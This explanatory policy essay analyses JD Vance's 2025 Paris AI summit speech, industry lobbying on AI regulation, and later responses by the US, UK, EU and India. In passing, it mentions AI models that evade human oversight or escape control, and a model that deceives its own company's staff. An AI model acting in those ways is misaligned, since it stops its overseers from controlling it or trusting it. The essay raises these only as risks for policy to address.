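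OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported the aim of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security. It praised the Biden order and said it had endorsed a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. It also warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and companies out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Anthropic, however, judged that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that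 September.

SB 1047 would have been a poor way for large companies to keep out small ones, because it left small developers alone. It could still have hurt AI startups as they grew. Reed told the Senate that exempting small businesses from a privacy law only postpones the problem, since a growing business loses its exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor. But a company that can spend $100 million on a model can probably afford to test it, so the barrier would have been low compared with the price of the computing power.

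**2025: a request for voluntary rules and legal protection.** By the time Vance spoke in Paris, OpenAI had moved further from licensing. OpenAI (2025) sent its advice on the Action Plan to the White House on 13 March, a month after the speech, and quoted Vance in its opening paragraph. It asked for a partnership with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although the bill had already failed. It also counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year.

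OpenAI still wanted the government to work on risk. It suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single point of contact for companies, and it wanted federal standards for testing frontier models and guarding them against national security risks. But it no longer asked for an agency with the power to refuse approval. According to Just Security, Anthropic, Google and many research groups also sent comments, so OpenAI's letter does not represent the whole industry.

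Altman completed the change in person on 8 May 2025, when he testified to the Senate with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing reports that they urged a hands-off approach and notes how far Altman had moved since 2023. The hearing was about winning the global AI race, according to Fortune (2025), so the senators' questions had changed too.

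Vance was therefore describing the politics of 2023. By February 2025, the company most associated with asking for safety rules had opposed the country's main binding proposal, and soon afterwards it asked for relief from similar rules. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents many incumbents, welcomed the Paris speech. Richards (2025), its senior director for technology policy, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift".

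OpenAI's 2025 letter also shows that companies can seek protection from competitors without mentioning safety. The company described DeepSeek, a Chinese rival whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January, as subsidized and controlled by the Chinese state. It proposed that security requirements for data centers in allied countries could include a ban on Chinese-made models that violate privacy and create security risks. The danger may be real, but a ban would also remove a cheap competitor. Vance's question about who benefits therefore applies to the ban, and to liability protection, as much as to a safety test.

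Vance's own position also serves business interests. 404 Media's *AI maxers thrilled with Trumps vice president pick JD Vance* lists the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the backers of his venture capital firm, Narya Capital. Investors in young companies gain when those companies face fewer rules. VentureBeat's *Trump VP pick JD Vance praised for comments* reported that supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, had praised his Senate remarks for a similar reason. These interests don't make him wrong about regulation, just as an incumbent's interest in a safety rule doesn't make the rule bad. A large drug company may be glad that clinical trials are too expensive for its smaller rivals, but the trials still catch dangerous drugs.

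Vance said only that officials "ought to ask" whom a safety rule serves. That is good advice, including for people who want strong AI rules. The question becomes a bad argument only when someone rejects a rule just because a large company once liked the idea.

### Do safety rules lead to censorship?

Vance moved straight from incumbents to "downright ahistorical social agendas". His examples were AI image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Earlier in the speech he had attacked the Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation". Together these passages suggest an argument like this:

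1. Governments, companies and nonprofits have already used AI to promote their social views.
2. Governments use rules against misinformation to keep adults from opinions that officials dislike.
3. AI safety rules would give governments similar power over what AI systems say.
4. So governments should not adopt such rules, and American AI should be free from ideological bias.

Vance's argument depends on a link he never stated, between AI safety rules and control over speech. Without that link, his complaints about platforms and image generators would have no bearing on AI safety.

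American politicians' earlier statements give it some support. Harris had counted misinformation among the safety problems. At the May 2023 hearing, Democratic Senator Mazie Hirono brought up a fake picture of Trump's arrest, then asked what kind of licensing scheme could protect the country from "harmful content". A senator who distrusted her party could easily conclude that an agency created to stop dangerous models would end up ruling on political pictures. Schmitt drew that conclusion in July 2024, when he accused the Biden administration of planning to use AI regulation to "silence their political opponents", citing a Federal Communications Commission proposal on AI in political advertising.

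Altman's answer to Hirono shows why the link is not a necessary one. He suggested requiring labels on AI-generated images, which would leave the fake picture in circulation. He said licensing was for much more powerful future systems, and Hirono agreed that labeling did not need a licensing scheme. Testing whether a model can copy itself onto other computers or give useful help with nerve gas involves no judgment about anyone's opinions, although a developer may then decide to withhold the nerve gas information. The law can require these tests without regulating misinformation, and SB 1047, which focused on catastrophic risks, tried to do this.

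Vance drew a similar line himself. He said that preventing a predator from preying on a child online is "quite different" from preventing an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He was right, and the distinction undermines a general suspicion of safety rules, because a government can act against a serious harm without policing opinion. His description of the Digital Services Act was also loose. The act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to assess wider risks, including risks to elections and public debate, but it does not outlaw false opinions. Vance's defenders can fairly reply that a platform facing large fines may remove lawful posts to be safe.

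The image generators are a weak example for a different reason. Vance was probably thinking of Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of this kind in February 2024 until Google switched off its images of people. No American law required this. Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse, did it badly, and corrected itself after public ridicule. If anything, the episode supports Vance's worry about "massive players" that use AI to influence what people think. Fewer rules would leave that private power in place. Vance's answer would presumably be competition, since he promised "big tech, little tech, and all other developers" a level playing field.

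Vance also promised that the administration would ensure that American AI systems are free from ideological bias and never restrict citizens' right to free speech. To keep them free from bias, someone has to decide which answers are biased, and people disagree about that as sharply as they disagree about misinformation. If a government official decides, the government is again judging what an AI system may say. Vance did not explain how he would avoid this.

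### Which dangers did Vance accept?

Vance took the dangers of hostile governments seriously and spent more than a minute and a half on them. He said some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and that the administration would block such efforts, "full stop". He never named China, but he was clearly referring to it when he warned against cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian states.

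| Danger | What Vance said about it in Paris |
|---|---|
| Theft of American AI and chip technology | Accepted it as real and promised protection, with allies' help |
| Surveillance, censorship and propaganda by hostile states | Accepted them as real and promised to block them |
| Reliance on equipment from authoritarian states | Warned other governments against it |
| Predators who target children online | Accepted this as a reason to make the internet safe |
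| Loss of jobs to AI | Denied that AI would replace people |
| Biased decisions about benefits, hiring or policing | No mention; he spoke only of ideological bias |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No mention |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | No direct mention; he warned that hostile states would infiltrate information networks |
| Accidents and unreliable systems | No mention |
| Models that evade human control | No mention |

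Nearly all the dangers Vance accepted involve a person or government that means to do harm. The same is true of his closing story. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, and he called such weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison works for theft and enemy states, but it leaves out the danger that people in charge of an AI system will lose control of it, since a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up. Yet nine months before the speech, the United States had signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which named evading human oversight as a possible severe risk.

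Vance's omission of biological weapons is harder to explain, because terrorists who had them would plainly be the wrong hands. He may have thought his promise to protect American technology from "theft and misuse" covered them, or he may have left them out because they had been a main subject of the summits he was criticizing. The speech is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a fifteen-minute address to foreign leaders is weak evidence about what the administration would ignore.

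Vance promised to prevent theft, but he did not mention that the government would need to know how well companies guard their models' weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. The Biden order had required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department how well they guarded theirs, but Trump revoked that requirement three weeks before Vance spoke.

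## How did safety advocates and supporters read the speech?

Vance said so little about which dangers concerned him that listeners could interpret his fifteen-minute speech quite differently. Many safety advocates concluded that the US government was turning away from the risks of advanced AI. Free-market groups, business lobbyists and investors were delighted, because they concluded that it was rejecting European-style regulation. A smaller number of analysts thought Vance had mainly attacked large companies, content rules and European law, and had left room for work on the most extreme risks.

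### How much of the criticism was about Vance?

Some of the best-known criticism from that week was aimed at the summit's Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, not at Vance's speech. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the declaration. The United States and Britain did not. Safety advocates had attacked a draft as soon as it appeared the week before in *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI objected that it contained nothing about the security risks of superintelligent systems. Stuart Russell, a leading professor of computer science, called its failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* shows that Russell was talking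 about the draft, days before Vance spoke.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments, urged governments not to sign the summit declaration, arguing that it was too vague and unambitious. The Trump administration did not sign, though for other reasons. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment.

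Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, both said that the summit had missed an opportunity. Neither mentioned Vance. Bengio wrote on X that world leaders needed to take the major risks of AI much more seriously, in a post quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). He had coordinated the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by about 100 experts that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Discussion of the report in Paris took place in a back room, according to a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Sessions on emerging threats and on companies' safety plans moved to hotels around the city.

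The French hosts had pushed safety aside before Vance arrived. The day before Vance's speech, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Stanford professor Rob Reich told Stanford HAI that the whole event was a major shift from risk and safety to opportunity. Much of Vance's audience already agreed with his opening, so it is hard to separate the effect of the speech from that of the summit.

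Some critics did target Vance himself. Transformer called his contribution "jingoistic accelerationism"; accelerationism is the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. The most pessimistic commentators concluded that he opposed any precaution against AI disasters. Much of the speech supports this reading, including its opening line and the fact that it does not mention engineered viruses or models that escape control. But to reach it, these critics had to discount his vague assurance that not all safety concerns would be dropped and his promise to protect American AI from theft and misuse. He would have had little reason to include either if he thought AI carried no serious risks.

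### Was the problem the policy or the signal?

The critics also disagreed about where the harm lay. Some wanted specific government actions that Vance showed no sign of supporting. Others worried more about what companies, officials and foreign governments would conclude from hearing an American vice president talk about safety that way.

Amodei complained mainly about policy. In the statement Anthropic published, he welcomed the safety plans that more than 16 AI companies had committed to, and he asked governments to enforce openness about those plans. He also wanted governments to help measure, alongside outside evaluators, whether models could assist with cyberattacks or weapons, or act dangerously on their own.

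On other matters, Amodei and Vance were closer than the phrase "missed opportunity" suggests. Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI, feared that authoritarian states would use it for military dominance, and thought the chip supply chain deserved more attention. They were furthest apart on jobs. Vance had said AI would never replace human beings, while Amodei expected it could cause the largest change to the global labor market in history and wanted governments to start measuring the effects.

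Vance could answer that an established company was asking for rules it already followed. Anthropic had published the first safety plan of this kind in September 2023, so a duty to disclose such plans would have required little change from it. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't apply to professors like Bengio and Russell. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously, also pointed out in *Emergency blog post* that AI executives kept raising alarms about catastrophe even though they had little incentive to do so under the new administration.

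Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, was more worried about the international process begun at Bletchley, which he said Paris had "guillotined". Transformer described the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem. A government that holds back its own companies while others race ahead puts only itself at a disadvantage, so each has a reason to race unless they all agree to hold back. Once the country with the leading companies has said it means to win, other governments have less reason to show restraint. That worry would remain even if American agencies quietly went on testing models.

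The signal to companies mattered because their safety pledges were voluntary. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that such pledges work only while people care enough to shame the companies that break them. His example was Mistral, France's leading AI company, which had promised in Seoul to publish a safety plan, had not done so by the Paris summit, and seemed to face no consequences. CSIS noticed that even companies that had kept their promises talked on stage about innovation and new products instead of presenting their plans. Vance caused none of this, but it suggests that companies notice what governments want to hear. If so, a speech like his could weaken their pledges without any change in the law.

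Observers took Vance's remarks as a sign that AISI's focus would change, and the week after the speech Axios reported that the administration was targeting AISI as part of its mass firings of recently hired federal employees. This is weak evidence that the speech led to the firings, because the cuts covered recent hires across the government and most of AISI's staff were recent hires. A former senior Commerce staffer told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, appealed to Vance's own goal, saying that losing so many technical experts would gravely undermine America's ability to lead in AI.

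### What did supporters like about it?

On the day of the speech, Adam Thierer, who had defended the Republican pledge to repeal the Biden order, praised it in R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. He welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe. He preferred "permissionless innovation", under which people may build and sell new things without asking permission first. He also argued that if regulation ruins Western technology companies, authoritarian governments will fill the gap, and free speech and civil rights will suffer. He thought the most important part of the speech was its offer to Europe, which could still change course and work with the United States.

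Thierer accurately described what Vance said about regulation, but he left out Vance's qualification about safety and did not say what a government should do about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. He called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based", and the phrases he quoted as proof are about biased or ineffective systems and threats to people's rights. He did not mention the Biden order's weapons provisions, which are harder to dismiss as mere fear. Permissionless innovation works well when a bad product can be withdrawn and its customers compensated. The safety advocates were thinking of cases where neither is possible, such as a model that anyone can download and that gives real help with a weapon.

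Richards, of the US Chamber of Commerce, used the speech to ask Congress for a single national strategy. Vance had named only European laws, but Richards warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering similar ones. Richards still wanted some rules, and the Chamber favored a risk-based approach that would rely mostly on existing laws. Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and he took this as a sign that other countries were reframing the subject too. The renaming supports him only on the wording, because the British government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

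Investors and executives tended to praise the speech's tone and economic promise. Katherine Boyle, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Fox News Radio that the most important part was Vance's statement that AI would not replace the American worker. She compared him to Ronald Reagan as a communicator. The Free Press, for which Boyle also writes, admired the speech's mix of nationalism and optimism about technology. Sam Altman told Fox News that Vance "said a lot of things that I really liked", especially about the scale of the economic opportunity.

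Boyle had picked the promise with the least substance, that AI would assist workers and not replace them. Brundage, who had helped build a team to study AI and jobs, wrote that there was "no plan" to ensure this. In remarks prepared for the summit the day before Vance spoke, Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned that AI would probably displace many millions of people within five years. If Vance acted on his promise, it could also become awkward for investors, since some AI companies hope to sell systems that do whole jobs.

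Others were glad to see safety lose its place on the agenda but did not want deregulation. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) that fear of human extinction had distracted governments from real dangers, including disinformation, new kinds of cyberattack, and amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. He thought policymakers had adopted "AI safety" as a vague phrase that could cover such risks while also satisfying people who feared extinction. He wanted the testing bodies to continue "under whatever name", and he cited the evaluations that the American and British institutes had carried out on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

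*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed a similar move away from "unrealistic risks". In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford AI ethics specialists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also approved of less talk about existential threats, but they called the summit "a missed opportunity", as Amodei had. MacCarthy also used the phrase, but for the American and British refusal to sign a declaration that would have confirmed the move away from speculative risks. The phrase could therefore mean either that leaders had talked too little about catastrophe or that they had not done enough to drop the subject.

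MacCarthy's optimism had more to do with the summit and Britain than with Vance. MacCarthy called loss of control far-fetched without giving an argument, and Vance had shown little interest in most of the dangers MacCarthy considered real.

### Did Vance leave room for work on dangerous models?

Brundage wrote the most careful version of the middle reading on the day of the speech. He thought it plausible that Vance would accept safety regulation if it was light, aimed only at the most extreme risks, and not captured by large technology companies. He reasoned that Vance had minimized the other risks, directly or by implication, but had also said that safety could not be dropped entirely, which left the extreme risks. He found Vance's acknowledgment that safety still mattered stronger in some respects than anything in the leaked declaration.

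The inference is shaky. Vance did not mention extreme risks either, and a politician may leave out a subject because he accepts it, rejects it, or has not thought much about it. His qualification does rule out total indifference. Neither Thierer nor Richards quoted it, but Wes Hodges of the conservative Heritage Foundation did. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) identified the European Union, large technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party as targets, but not people who test models for dangerous abilities. Hodges was hardly a defender of safety rules, and he praised the idea of out-innovating "safety first" nations, so his reading is some evidence that even admirers did not hear an attack on testing as such.

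Brundage was more hopeful about Vance's promise to protect AI technology and semiconductors from theft and misuse. Because Vance listed AI technology separately from semiconductors, Brundage took it to mean model weights, or the code and methods behind them. He called security "in some respects" the new safety, since he thought it was just as neglected and slow to build. He hoped both parties could support it because it had no ideological baggage.

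Security covers only part of the problem, though. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell access to a model that helps a customer plan an attack, or build one that deceives the company's own staff. Locks and background checks would catch neither problem, but an evaluation might. Vance promised protection against thieves and hostile states and did not promise any testing. The middle reading is right about whom he attacked, but that is weak evidence that the government will check what models can do.

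Wildeford reached a similar view to Brundage's without relying on what Vance might have meant. He agreed with Vance about American leadership, theft, authoritarian censorship and excessive regulation, and was glad that the United States had not signed the declaration. He thought Vance was wrong to treat calls for safety rules as mainly a plot by large technology companies, because those companies generally lobbied against regulation. He expected the Action Plan to show what the speech meant, which was sensible because Vance had spoken for fifteen minutes in general terms.

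### Which predictions can be checked?

CSIS reported that, during the summit, people widely expected the American AI Safety Institute (AISI) to drop "safety" from its name, as the British institute did days later. AISI did so in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a rebranding. MacCarthy had ended his article by asking whether the institute would survive the review of Biden's policies, and it did, under the new name.

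Brundage had suggested watching what happened to Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which tied data center permits to security conditions. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, which counts against Brundage's hopes, though he had allowed that Trump might replace it.

Wildeford correctly predicted that the consensus of 2026 would be quite different from that of Paris, because it had changed every year since 2022. In June 2026 Trump ordered voluntary government testing of new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government also abruptly cut off access to Anthropic's frontier models that month, which made European companies and officials feel their dependence on American technology much more sharply. These actions are not permissionless innovation, so Thierer's account of the speech was a poor guide to policy sixteen months later. The most pessimistic critics were also wrong if they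 expected the administration to take no precautions.

Some commentators had also written off international cooperation on AI risk, which was premature, at least with regard to talks. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI during Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). These talks fall far short of the binding agreements that Transformer had called for.

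Amodei made the boldest forecast. He wrote that AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Soon after the summit he said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference would "look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025). 2030 is still years away, but one of the dangers he had asked governments to measure, cyberattacks, led his own company to limit the release of a model in 2026.

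## How did allied governments respond?

The European Commission dropped a proposed law on AI liability on the day Vance spoke, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days later. Most of the evidence from before the speech suggests that he had less influence on these decisions than the timing implies. European governments had worried about growth and foreign competition since at least 2024, and France had planned the summit around those worries.

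### A summit about opportunity

France was the first to drop the word "safety". The Bletchley meeting was called a "safety" summit, but France called the Paris one an "action" summit, and according to CSIS, "action" meant adopting AI. In July 2024, while Biden was still president, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) had already advised France to hone its "alternative vision".

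The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the five topics that France chose: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, as did the International AI Safety Report, which was published less than two weeks before the summit and ended up in a back room. The summit was also due to produce the risk thresholds promised in Seoul, according to TVC News, but it produced none.

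Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit and wrote about it for RUSI, remembers speakers dismissing existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onward. He also heard little about the harms AI was already doing, although some critics of the catastrophe debate had hoped governments would turn to those instead.

French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund. They were reacting to their competitors. In January, OpenAI had announced its $500 billion Stargate project, and DeepSeek's success that month had encouraged governments to back national champions. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* also cites a $137 billion plan from the Bank of China.

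India co-chaired the summit and cared more about its other theme, public benefit. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, speaking moments before Vance, asked for "collective, global efforts" to set standards, address risks and build trust. Modi also wanted wider access to AI, especially for poorer countries. India and France were among nine governments that backed Current AI, a new $400 million foundation for open datasets and tools. Vance could therefore agree with his hosts about investment and growth, but not about global rules.

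### What the declaration contained

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration, according to the list Canada's prime minister published with the text, though CSIS counts one more. China and India signed, as did most of America's closest allies, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Germany. Six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are missing from the list: the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey.

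The signatories set out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The signatories of the summit statement welcomed a platform for public-interest AI projects and an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The EU's member states approved the text as a "non-binding instrument", so signing it did not oblige anyone to pass a law.

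In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They named no other danger in that paragraph, and they didn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape control anywhere in the statement. From a Republican point of view, they had kept the wrong part of AI safety, the work on misinformation, and left out the part on weapons.

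Vance's speech cannot explain these omissions, because negotiators had already finished the text. The Commission showed EU governments drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. All the delegations had approved it by the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council sent its members the text the next day as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), noting only a small update to the title.

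American diplomats may still have influenced the wording before then. RUSI's commentary cites a Times report that the United States had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, and the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but mentions the environment and UN resolutions. If the report is right, the United States got one of its three demands, the omission that most disappointed safety advocates.

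### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government did not immediately explain its refusal, Reuters reported, so journalists looked for reasons in Vance's speech. Hallam pointed to the speech's warnings about excessive regulation and ideological bias. A source close to the organizers told PYMNTS that they had expected the United States to abstain because it resisted strict regulation.

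The language about inclusion, the environment and the UN explains the refusal of this text better than regulation does, since the text contained no regulation. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, experts suggested that some people might see the call for AI to be inclusive and to follow international frameworks as the kind of "ideological bias" Vance had condemned. The promise on information integrity also fits this explanation, because Vance attacked the policing of "so-called misinformation" in the same speech.

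Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A British source told PYMNTS that the government objected to particular wording it had been unable to change, and that the Paris summit took a different approach from Britain's 2023 summit. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to Reuters.

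The British explanation sounds like something Bengio or Amodei could have said. The day before the speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle pledged that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease the Americans, according to a Times article reposted by Storyfa. His pledge is some evidence against the suspicion that Britain was really trying to stay on good terms with Washington, because those rules govern platforms, the area where Vance was pressing hardest.

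### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the Paris speech, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK institute would become the AI Security Institute. Vance addressed the same conference that day and accused European governments of suppressing free speech.

The UK government announcement *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from Kyle's department, described an institute focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defense ministry's laboratory, and a new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement did not mention disinformation by name, though work on it would probably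 have fallen under freedom of speech.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ten days after the announcement, he wrote to the chair of the science and technology committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025).

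These claims are mostly right. Sunak had set up the UK institute to study frontier AI, and testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks was central to its work from the beginning. But "always" goes too far. The institute's February 2024 progress report described testing models for bias as part of its early work, so the government was giving up a small part of what the institute did.

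Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* said the British government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". One of them, Michael Birtwistle, works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Many safety advocates had objected to Paris because they thought governments had stopped caring about catastrophe, while Birtwistle worried that catastrophe and crime would be the only AI risks the government still addressed.

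The substance of the UK's announcement was almost certainly ready before Vance spoke. Starmer's government is unlikely to have planned a new research team on criminal misuse, a partnership with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic in the three days after his speech. It had also published a plan to speed up the use of AI in January and announced a ban on AI tools made for generating child abuse images earlier in February.

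The UK institute had no power over what anyone could say, so the public promise that it would stay away from freedom of speech was probably aimed at American listeners. Vance's election mattered more to that wording than his speech did, because his party had been attacking AI policy as censorship since 2023. American influence on legislation was probably greater. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. On 24 February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

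### The European Commission's retreat

The European Commission's change of course coincided most closely with the speech. On 11 February 2025 it adopted its program for the year, which listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals to withdraw.

The Commission proposed that directive in 2022. Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when the harmful decision came from a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. People harmed by AI still have some protection, because the EU revised its product liability law in 2024 to cover software. Member states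 must apply the revised law from 9 December 2026.

Officials could not have written and approved a year's program in the hours after Vance's speech, and the ideas in it were older. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, had delivered a report on European competitiveness to von der Leyen in September 2024. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he argued that the EU's approach to technology companies was hampering innovation. Vance made much the same complaint five months later. Before he spoke, the Commission had adopted a plan based on Draghi's findings, on 29 January 2025, and promised to cut companies' reporting burden by at least a quarter.

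Draghi's report shows that France and the EU had begun to turn toward lighter AI regulation the year before the Paris summit. The public heard about the change at the summit, where Macron and von der Leyen both promised to cut red tape, and *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* treats the summit as the turning point.

The reasons for the delay to the AI Act are harder to determine. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. CeSIA, a French think tank that works on preventing major AI risks, sharply criticized the package in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simplifying the rules?"), complaining that AI providers would be able to decide for themselves that their systems were exempt.

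The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of a year. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures.

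American pressure could have had an effect by then, because Trump spent part of 2025 threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But Europe also had its own reasons. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and in July 2025 executives from large European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

The European Commission's treatment of the two laws Vance had singled out in Paris, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, helps separate these causes. The Commission proposed narrowing parts of the GDPR in November 2025, but it kept the Digital Services Act and in December fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under it. If Brussels had mainly been trying to satisfy Vance, the Digital Services Act would have been the obvious law to soften. Instead it made its largest concessions on the AI Act, which he had not mentioned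 and which European companies disliked.

The delay also left the rules for frontier models unchanged. Developers of the models with the greatest risks have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. According to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), the Commission's powers over general-purpose models allow it to demand documents, have a model evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. CeSIA doubted whether the Commission would use these powers and signed an open letter asking it to do so, along with six other European organizations, Bengio, Russell and one of the act's lead negotiators.

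The EU postponed the protections against the kind of harm Harris had described in London, such as biased employment decisions, but kept its powers over the most capable models. Britain had made a similar choice when it renamed its institute.

### France and India

Macron already wanted lighter AI regulation before Vance spoke. In November 2023, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general AI models in the AI Act. On the first evening of the Paris summit, the day before Vance's speech, Macron said Europe had to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". He returned to regulation in his closing address, after Vance had left. He too wanted less red tape, but he differed from Vance in arguing that people would reject AI as unreliable without regulation that gave them reason to trust it.

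India's policy also predates the speech. Its government announced its own safety institute on 30 January 2025, and Modi, who spoke before Vance in Paris, made access for developing countries his theme. India then hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and called it the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries sent official delegations, according to CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The governments arranged their final declaration around seven "chakras", a term from Indian religious traditions for centers of energy in the body. One was about democratizing AI resources and another about trustworthy AI. None of the seven imposed any obligations, as CeSIA's title implies.

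Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did Britain and China. It could support a statement of shared hopes while opposing any international body that might act on it. The Paris declaration had been just as voluntary, so this is further evidence that fear of regulation did not keep the Americans from signing it.

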